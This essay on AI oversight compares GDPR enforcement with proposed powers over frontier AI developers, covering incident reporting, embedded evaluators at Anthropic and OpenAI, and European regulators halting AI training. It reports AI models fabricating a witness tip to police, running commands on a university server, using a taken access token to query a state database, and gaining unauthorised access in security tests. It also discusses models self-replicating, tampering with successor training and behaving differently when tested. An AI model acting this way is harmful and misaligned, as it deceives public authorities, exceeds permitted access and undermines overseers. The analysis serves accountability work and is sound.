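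On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about the case. Its message came from a supposed witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

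Suppose the page had belonged to the Irish police and the GDPR applied. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model left the name and contact fields empty, and both the witness and the stranger were invented, so the tip probably contained no personal data. If it had named a real neighbour, the accuracy principle might have applied, but the duty to report a breach would not have, since nobody's data had leaked. Data law would address the use of the neighbour's data, but largely not the fabrication of evidence in a murder case.

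The incidents on servers come closer to a data breach. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how one model ran commands on a university's server, while another took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved. If either system had exposed personal data, Article 33 would have required the university or the agency to report the breach, because the data was theirs. Causing the breach would not by itself have given the model's developer the same duty. Leaving the report to the victim makes sense for ordinary hacking, because hackers would not report themselves, but it makes much less sense when the intruder is a model whose developer keeps a full record of what happened and the victim may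 not have noticed anything.

The AI Act rightly puts the duty on the developer, but its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The university server incident might qualify if the AI Office thought it was serious enough. The false tip almost certainly would not. An overseer would surely still want to hear about it, because the next false tip might name someone and get past the spam filter.

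If a 72-hour duty had covered the tip, the outcome would have depended on when the clock started:

- **18 July:** the model submits the tip.
- **28 September:** Anthropic discovers it.
- **1 October:** a 72-hour deadline expires, counting from the discovery.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police, by their account. Anthropic's report gives 8 October.
- **9 October:** Anthropic publishes its report.

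The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach runs from when an organisation becomes aware of it, which under the EDPB's guidance means when it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. On that reading, Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about six days. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review, but this would be a weak excuse under Article 33, which allows a company to report first and investigate afterwards. The deadline would also have applied to telling the regulator, so the police might still have been told later.

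Six days is a small part of the delay, since 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic had noticed anything. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A lawyer could argue that the clock should start earlier, because from July Anthropic's own files contained a record of what the model did. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could hardly have claimed that nobody there knew about it if an employee had sent the tip. But accepting it would make companies liable for failing to report things that no human had seen.

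A reporting deadline that starts on discovery has a worse flaw, because it gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. The GDPR partly corrects for this with a separate duty of security, which in practice requires companies to be able to detect breaches. An AI law would need something similar, such as a duty to search the records of agents with internet access within a set number of days.

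Such searches are feasible but can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. The fourth, from January, came to light only after August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and noticed that it had missed a set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as severe. The episode suggests that a duty to search would work better if someone outside the company could ask what the search had covered.

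### Whether the overseer should weigh the costs of caution

Critics doubt that data protection authorities take the drawbacks of stricter duties seriously. Soon after the Opinion came out, Barczentewicz argued in *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform* that the authorities behave as if their sole job were to maximise privacy. He complained that the Opinion lists many measures a developer can try, without any guarantee that they will be enough. Regulators in other fields sometimes promise not to act against companies that meet clear conditions. Without such a promise, he thinks, a developer at risk of a heavy fine may avoid the EU.

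Barczentewicz's deeper objection is to the data protection authority as an institution, because it can do great damage to economic growth or free expression without anyone holding it responsible. Companies will argue for their own interests, but these may include privacy rules that keep competitors out, so the public's interest in cheaper services or new medicines may have no advocate. Politicians could speak for it, but the authorities' independence excludes them. Barczentewicz considers the GDPR's text flexible enough and would change who enforces it. He suggests politically accountable officials, authorities with broader mandates, or privacy enforcers who have to persuade an ordinary court before anyone is punished.

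The objection is stronger for AI than for privacy. If an overseer delays a model that would have found dangerous software flaws or sped up medical research, the people who lose out will probably never know, but the overseer will be publicly blamed if it approves a model that helps someone commit an atrocity. Officials therefore have good reason to be too cautious, even if they are required to consider the benefits.

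Supporters of a single mandate can reply that it makes a regulator more reliable. A regulator that must also promote growth can always find a reason to drop a case against an important company, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made a sensible compromise or gave in. A narrow mandate gives courts and parliaments a clearer standard for judging the regulator, and plenty of others in government already defend growth. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was promoting the industry it regulated. Half a century later, however, Congress was dissatisfied with the new arrangement too, and told the successor regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

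It is also unclear how much of the trouble in Europe comes from the mandate. Arnal shares the worry about innovation but mainly blames fragmentation. By her count, up to 46 authorities in the EU and its close partners could each interpret the GDPR differently. She would give the EDPB more power and resources, and have national authorities apply its conclusions without variation. Her main comparison is with the UK, where a privacy regulator with nearly the same law raised no objection to Meta's training plans three months before the EDPB issued its Opinion. This suggests a privacy authority can be quick and permissive, though the comparison is imperfect because British law also requires the regulator to consider economic growth.

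The law gives data protection authorities more than one aim. The Court of Justice held in the German case that they must balance privacy against the free movement of data, and when they apply the legitimate interest test, they must consider what a company gains. Barczentewicz complains that they do this half-heartedly.

It may help for an AI oversight body to decide whether a developer has breached its duties before considering the remedy. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether its developer tested it properly, does not depend on the model's benefits, financial or otherwise, and officials who consider those benefits at that stage will be tempted to let them influence the answer. Once officials have found a breach, they could consider the benefits lost through delay when choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban, and give written reasons that a court can review.

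## Powers to investigate and audit

An overseer needs evidence to find a breach, and the company under investigation usually holds most of it. Article 58(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives every data protection authority six investigative powers. The authority can:

- (a) order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks
- (b) carry out data protection audits
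- (c) review certifications, which are formal statements that a company's practices meet the GDPR's standards
- (d) notify a company of an alleged breach
- (e) obtain access to all personal data, and to all other information it needs for its tasks
- (f) obtain access to a company's premises, including its data processing equipment

Under Article 58(1)(a) of the GDPR, the company answers questions and decides which of its files are relevant. Under (e), officials can look at the data themselves. The audit power in (b) is the loosest, because Article 58 does not say what an audit must include or require the authority to suspect wrongdoing first. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses its equivalent power for audits that follow an annual plan based on risk. It handles investigations separately, opening them in response to a complaint or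 press report, or on its own initiative.

Entry to premises under (f) has the tightest conditions, because it must follow EU or national procedural law. In some countries the authority needs a judge's approval first. Notifying a company of an alleged breach mainly gives it a chance to respond. Companies also have a right to due process and can challenge any use of these powers in court. But refusing access is itself a breach, and the authority can fine a company for it.

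Article 58(1) of the GDPR does not mention interviewing staff or testing systems. An authority could argue that both fall under its right to obtain all the information it needs, and Article 58(6) lets national law add powers. A law on frontier AI would do better to name both powers.

### Documents, inspections, supervision and tests

An authority can examine a company in four ways. In a document request, it asks for records and written explanations. This takes few resources and can cover many topics, but officials see only what the company wrote down and sent. In an on-site inspection, officers visit the company to see for themselves. Under continuing supervision, the authority follows a company's plans over months or years, often without suspecting a breach. In a technical test, examiners run the system or search its data and record what they find.

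Inspections can help a data protection authority find out whether a reported breach is part of a wider problem. In October and November 2023, Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), reported that intruders had entered two disused psychiatric hospitals where it kept patients' paper records. The intruders had posted videos on social media. One building was contaminated with asbestos and the other with severe mould. The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in May 2024, and its officers made 12 site inspections around the country to find out whether the two hospitals were isolated cases.

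Letters to the HSE would probably not have settled that question. In April 2024 the HSE had learned from social media that someone had also got into a basement full of records at one of the hospitals. In August 2026 the DPC found that the HSE had stored records insecurely, kept some for too long and reported breaches late. It fined the HSE €645,000 and ordered it to audit every facility where it keeps paper files. The DPC's officers had inspected a sample, and the order leaves the complete check to the HSE. This is a sensible way for a small regulator to work, but it relies on the organisation that looked after the records badly.

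Inspectors can easily spot mould on a box of files, but they would learn much less from visiting a frontier AI developer's offices, because most of the evidence is in logs, model files and the memories of staff. The DPC's sampling would be easier to apply to AI developers. An overseer that learned of one badly monitored training run could choose a dozen others to examine, without letting the developer pick them.

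### How the DPC supervises AI before launch

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) rarely inspects large technology companies in this way. It deals with them much more often through supervision, which it calls a "voluntary, engagement-driven model" and distinguishes from formal inquiries. Companies describe a product before they launch it in Europe, and officials try to influence the design while it can still change. The law firm Arthur Cox counts 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. The DPC initiated 57% and companies initiated 43%.

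AI accounted for one in 35 of the DPC's engagements in 2021 and one in four in 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains 'fundamental' to AI regulation* (2026). A deputy commissioner told a conference that generative AI makes up 79% of the AI work (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI*). From 2021 to 2025 the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services. The Data Protection Commission (2026) named Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies, and said most of its AI engagements had ended in recommendations. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf, before the product launched in the EU, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

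The most common problem was that companies told people too little. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Companies sometimes withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as not wanting to help fraudsters evade fraud detection. The DPC told them that explaining a use of data afterwards could not replace telling people beforehand. It also objected to notices that were hard to find or that belonged to features people did not use. Another frequent subject was whether a company could rely on its "legitimate interests" to train AI on people's data.

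Supervision can change a company's plans quickly. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), the Data Protection Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. The people who had written to the agents' users would probably not have known. After a few weeks of talks, the companies committed not to do this. A formal inquiry would almost certainly have taken longer, and the companies might have done some training in the meantime.

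The statement says that the DPC will work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary, but it does not name the companies or explain how the DPC will check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has broken its commitment, or even whether it made one. The DPC is also the main source for the claim that supervision has brought "significant improvements" in compliance, and it is hard to know what the companies would have done without supervision.

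A company can also cooperate with supervision and still end up in a dispute. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, X shared its risk assessments with the DPC during discussions about its AI model, Grok, but the DPC took X to court in 2024. Nor does supervision give a company a licence. McCann FitzGerald notes that the DPC has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training.

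Supervision also relies heavily on documentation. The DPC's staff assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents, but none of these can show that a model behaves as the company believes it does.

### TikTok's corrected evidence

In April 2025, TikTok told the DPC that it had given inaccurate evidence to the inquiry into its transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok had maintained that staff in China could view the data remotely but that it did not store the data on servers there. That February, it discovered that servers in China had held a limited amount of European data. McCurry, in *TikTok fined €530 million by Ireland's watchdog*, reported that the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other authorities on 21 February, about two months before it learned of the mistake.

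The DPC could still fine TikTok because the breach it found concerned the remote access. TikTok had not shown that data its staff viewed from China had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Because the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate compliance, the DPC could decide the case without discovering where every file was. The DPC said it took the new information very seriously and was considering further action. TikTok said it had deleted the data.

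Nothing in the public account shows that TikTok lied. It may have believed what it told the DPC, and it corrected the record. But honest mistakes are in some ways a worse problem for a regulator than lies, because penalties for lying do little to prevent mistakes. A company's answers can only be as good as its knowledge of its own systems. Frontier developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic, for example, missed transcripts in its first search.

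The DPC already had the right to examine equipment, but using it would not necessarily have exposed TikTok's error. The DPC would have needed to know which servers to examine, and Irish officers cannot enter a data centre in China at will. Testing the company's claim would have required technical staff who could trace where data went. An easier method would be to ask how the company knew its statement was true, and then repeat part of that check.

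### What an auditor of a frontier developer needs

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Apollo is a research organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. It gives three main reasons:

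1. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. It might, for example, start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.
2. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when a model misbehaves.
3. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

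Apollo points to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came from a much earlier stage of development than a final test would cover. An auditor therefore needs access to models during training and internal use, and to records of earlier tests and of what the monitoring systems flagged. Apollo's second reason is that nobody can judge a company's procedures by testing a model from outside. That is hard to dispute, even though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself.

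An auditor also needs to interview staff, because records need explaining. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. People who work on a system often know which figures their colleagues distrust, but they rarely write this down.

Computing resources matter much more in AI oversight than in data protection. An official can inspect a database on a fairly ordinary computer, but repeating a capability test may mean running a large model thousands of times. An overseer who wanted to check Anthropic's search for unauthorised access would need a model to read millions of transcripts. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. Article 58 does not oblige companies to provide such resources,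 so an AI law would have to specify who pays for them.

The auditor must also keep secrets. A leaked description of how a developer trains its models could help competitors, and a leaked method for getting past a safeguard could help criminals. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A public overseer that held secrets from every developer would be a more attractive target.

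### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access had begun with a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

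Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to stand aside.

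The objection about withdrawal is correct, and it is the clearest argument for a statute. Bank supervisors do not need a bank's permission to stay. The objection about social ties is also serious, but METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

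Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts how a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

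Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

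The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic's own report had not. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less confident in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

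Although 1.97 is trivially different from 2, a firm "not yet" is substantially different from "perhaps already". TikTok's evidence was false, while Anthropic's public statement may well have been true and only left out the doubt. Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed such an omission.

A statutory overseer might not have published more of the evidence than METR did. Data protection authorities have a duty of secrecy as well, and an AI oversight body would need one. But the overseer would decide what to publish, and the developer would have to persuade a court to overrule it. The overseer could also act on evidence it kept secret, whereas METR can do little except publish.

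Powers over every developer would also help with the analysis. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. An overseer with internal data from several companies would be more likely to find out which is right.

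### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out narrower access, with separate agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. This is the longest stay of those with a published length. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds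 Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, but welcomed the choice of all four organisations.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and may request cuts to the report. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and it considers its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

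Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Outsiders know least about these models, and Apollo's first argument for earlier access depends on them. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but no one outside OpenAI's structure is required to read them.

OpenAI also restricts conversations with its employees. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could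 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable precaution because a casual remark may be mistaken. But it gives the company's official account priority over what its staff say, and official accounts can also be wrong, as TikTok's was for most of an inquiry. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

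A statute could remove most of these restrictions. Officials could choose whom to interview, promise confidentiality to employees who came forward, and read internal messages when they had good reason to. They could require formal confirmation of important facts and penalise false answers, without making publication depend on the answer. The company should still be able to object to an examiner on security grounds, but someone else should decide the objection. The AI Office already has some powers like these. A statute would add little to Goodfire's work, and a duty to report every fault to the government might stop OpenAI from inviting that kind of help.

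### What legal powers could cost in candour and skill

Staff may speak less freely to a regulator than to an outside evaluator the company has invited in. An engineer who tells an evaluator such as METR that a safety test seems weak is helping a colleague from another organisation. If the same remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to prepare the engineer first, and staff may stop writing down their doubts. The legal protections that come with formal powers also slow investigations, because a company can contest a demand that it might have met voluntarily without the threat of a penalty.

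The DPC's supervision offers some evidence that this drawback is tolerable. Companies initiate a large share of its engagements even though the DPC has also fined several of them heavily. They probably do so because a discussion before launch is less burdensome than an inquiry afterward, so the threat of enforcement may be why they talk. However, they mostly come to discuss plans. An AI oversight body would also need to hear about failures, which companies gain much less by revealing, and the DPC's figures don't include what companies withheld.

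An AI oversight body could separate supervision from formal inquiries, as the DPC does. It could also promise not to fine a developer for a fault that the developer promptly reported, while keeping the power to order a correction. The promise would have to exclude faults that the developer had known about and hidden. Developers would probably still test its limits.

A law can give a regulator access to models more easily than it can give it skilled staff. METR, an outside evaluator, secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, and its staff have examined the models of several leading developers. A new public body would struggle to recruit people with that experience and might spend its first years learning what METR already knows. It could instead appoint outside evaluators to work under its authority. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance. The public body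 would hold the right of access and choose the questions, and the evaluators would run the tests. The body would also have to apply stricter conflict-of-interest rules than those now faced by evaluators whom developers invite.

Investigators and auditors would probably both work on the developer's premises, as METR and Transluce do, so that sensitive files don't have to leave the building. But if they used the company's devices, the company might be able to see what they were looking at. An investigator who suspected staff of hiding something would need separate equipment and a way to copy evidence before anyone could delete it.

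## Powers to halt a product or a practice

An inquiry can take years, and the company usually continues the practice in the meantime. To stop the practice, a data protection authority can issue a corrective order, take an urgent provisional measure, or informally ask the company to stop, with an implied threat of formal action.

### Orders, urgent measures and requests

Article 58(2) of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to order a company to comply by a deadline, ban a use of data temporarily or permanently, or suspend data transfers out of the EU. The authority normally issues these corrective orders at the end of an inquiry, and in a cross-border case it must first send a draft to the other authorities concerned. An order lasts until it expires, the authority lifts it or a court annuls it. A company can appeal to a national court and ask for a stay, which would suspend the order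 during the appeal.

Article 66 lets an authority skip the usual consultation and adopt provisional measures immediately in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only in the authority's own country and last no more than three months. If the authority thinks a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an opinion or a binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks. National courts can suspend an urgent measure. Irish law adds another fast route, in which the DPC asks the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a use of data, but the company is under no obligation until a judge agrees.

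Officials can informally tell a company that a plan worries them and ask it to wait. The pause lasts as long as the company cooperates, and a court usually has nothing to suspend because the authority has made no formal decision. If the company refuses, the authority has to decide whether to use its formal powers.

### From the ChatGPT ban to Grok Bot

Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italian users' data on 30 March 2023. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it had no lead authority and the Garante could use its ordinary powers without invoking Article 66. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April. In those four weeks it published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*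 (2026).

OpenAI made these changes to a product used worldwide under pressure from a single national authority. It changed what it told people and which choices it gave them, but did not change the model itself. The Garante later fined OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the temporary ban has so far achieved more than the final decision.

In June 2024 Meta was about to train AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The privacy group noyb called on authorities in 11 countries to act, and the DPC told Meta to delay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta pauses AI data collection in EU*. Meta agreed about a week after noyb's call, before training began. *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes such a pause by a provider as voluntary and as following the DPC's intervention. Both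 descriptions are fair, since the DPC had issued no order but Meta knew that it could.

The pause lasted nearly a year, and the DPC used the time to get the EDPB's opinion on AI models. Meta rewrote its notices, made it easier to object, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to the models' output. Meta resumed in May 2025 under conditions that the Cross-Border Data Forum said "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems overstated, since Meta still trained on Europeans' public posts. The pause still improved the safeguards and gave the authorities time to work out what the law required.

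X began using European users' posts to train its Grok models on 7 May 2024 but did not offer an opt-out setting until 16 July, according to CPO Magazine. The DPC had been discussing the matter with X for months, and the Westmeath Independent's *Data Protection Commission 'surprised' over X move on user data* reported its surprise. In August the DPC made an urgent application to the High Court, the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the data, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent.

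How much X gave up is less clear. The suspension covered data that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024), while the law firm Pinsent Masons described a permanent commitment not to train Grok on any EU users' data. If the narrower account is right, X remained free to use later posts. The undertaking did not settle whether training Grok on public posts was lawful, and the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into that question the following April.

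The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. Two days later, dissatisfied with the answers, the Garante banned DeepSeek from using Italians' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers DeepSeek effectively excluded from the Italian market because the company did not engage with the GDPR's requirements. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not change its product to get the ban lifted.

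In November 2026 the DPC was dealing with X again. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered information about people other than its users, and X had trained models on that information. The DPC asked X to stop. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). It is unclear how long X took to agree.

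The Data Protection Commission said that by 4 December several companies had made commitments about sensitive data such as health information, in addition to the promises not to train on private messages. Such commitments are more effective when made before training. X can stop using Grok Bot's material to train new models, but any model already trained on it may stay in use unless X also agrees to withdraw that model.

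### The order against TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China on 14 September 2021, according to the High Court judgment *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025). More than three and a half years later, on 30 April 2025, the DPC fined TikTok and gave the company six months to make the transfers lawful or suspend them. TikTok appealed. A judge stayed the order well before its 29 November deadline, according to Echo Live's *Court grants stay on suspension of TikTok data transfers to China*, and on 13 November Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy extended the stay until the appeal was over.

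PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, set out his reasoning, which had four main steps:

1. **The test.** The DPC wanted the strict test that applies to suspending EU measures, because other countries' authorities had reviewed its draft. Mulcahy held that the decision was still a national measure. He therefore applied the Irish test, which asks where the greatest risk of injustice lies.
2. **TikTok's losses.** The accountancy firm Grant Thornton estimated $1.7 billion in lost profits over three years and $3.1 billion to move thousands of jobs out of China. The DPC's expert questioned the figures. Mulcahy found that nobody could calculate the loss reliably, so damages might not make up for it if TikTok won.
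3. **The risk to users.** The rights of 159 million Europeans deserved "very considerable weight". But the DPC had found only that TikTok failed to show its users' data had equivalent protection in China. It had not found that the protection was actually missing.
4. **The DPC's own pace.** The DPC had investigated for years without using Article 66, and had then given TikTok six months to comply. This suggested that a few more months would do limited harm.

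TikTok had to pursue its appeal promptly and tell its users about the DPC's decision. Mulcahy's view of the balance was that "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain" (*High Court: Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*, Irish Legal News).

The third step is awkward for regulators. TikTok's duty to demonstrate compliance made the breach easier to prove but weakened the argument for stopping the practice at once, because a failure to demonstrate protection is not proof of harm. The fourth step may also give regulators a reason to set unreasonably short deadlines, because a company given a reasonable time to comply can cite the deadline as evidence that the matter isn't urgent.

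The Supreme Court kept the stay in place on 30 April 2026. The High Court had already heard TikTok's appeal, so the stay would last only a relatively short time, RTÉ reported. But the Supreme Court made it harder for companies to get such a stay in future. A company now needs a "strong case" that is likely to succeed at trial before a judge considers the balance of harm, and irreparable loss does not guarantee a stay, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*. The court called a stay in such cases a "wholly exceptional" remedy, according to Byrne Wallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial*.

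Mulcahy decided most of the appeal on 3 June 2026. He upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) identified two errors. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted. It had also concluded, without explaining why, that the privacy measures in TikTok's Project Clover did not justify a different order. Neither error affected the finding of a breach, but both might have affected the choice of remedy.

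On 30 June, Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, said that if it decided to impose new sanctions, the process would start afresh and TikTok could appeal again (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). By then, 14 months after the original decision, the order to suspend transfers had never taken effect. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* noted that TikTok could continue the transfers while the DPC reconsidered.

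The inquiry may have done some good. TikTok introduced Project Clover while the inquiry was under way, though TikTok had other reasons to reassure governments about China. The DPC could also have avoided the errors that lost it the order by reading the opinion and explaining its view of the new safeguards. A better-reasoned decision might have survived, but the stay would still have delayed its enforcement for months.

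### Why some companies stopped quickly

| Case | What the authority did | Time until conduct changed | Had the practice begun? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Temporary ban | Service blocked almost at once, privacy changes within four weeks | Yes | Complied |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Request | About a week after noyb's public call | No | Agreed to pause |
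| X's AI training, 2024 | Court application after months of talks | Days after the application, three months after X began | Yes | Gave an undertaking |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Ban | Two days from the first questions to the ban | Yes | Did not engage |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | Request | Unclear | Yes | Suspended the practice |
| TikTok's transfers, 2025–26 | Corrective order after an inquiry | The order never took effect before the court cancelled it | Yes | Went to court |

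Reaching a company before launch helps because it can still change the product's design without disappointing users. According to McCann FitzGerald, the DPC asked OpenAI for a technical demonstration of ChatGPT Agent and obtained clearer information for users before the product's EU launch in July 2025. But early contact can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT already had a large public following when the Garante banned it, and X had been training on people's posts for three months.

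The cost of complying explains more. Meta had to wait a year to train on the same posts, OpenAI had to write a notice and build some settings, and X gave up one of its many sources of training data. These steps were cheap and mostly reversible, and none of the companies is known to have deleted or retrained a model as a result. TikTok, by contrast, said that compliance would cost it billions and require it to move thousands of jobs.

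Most of the quick results also depended on the company's consent, but that consent depends partly on what complying would cost and on the threat of something worse. X talked to the DPC for months without halting the practice, then gave way within days of the court application. DeepSeek was the exception because the Garante imposed its ban without waiting for agreement. That may have worked because DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy. A company with offices, staff and much of its revenue in the EU would have more reason to fight.

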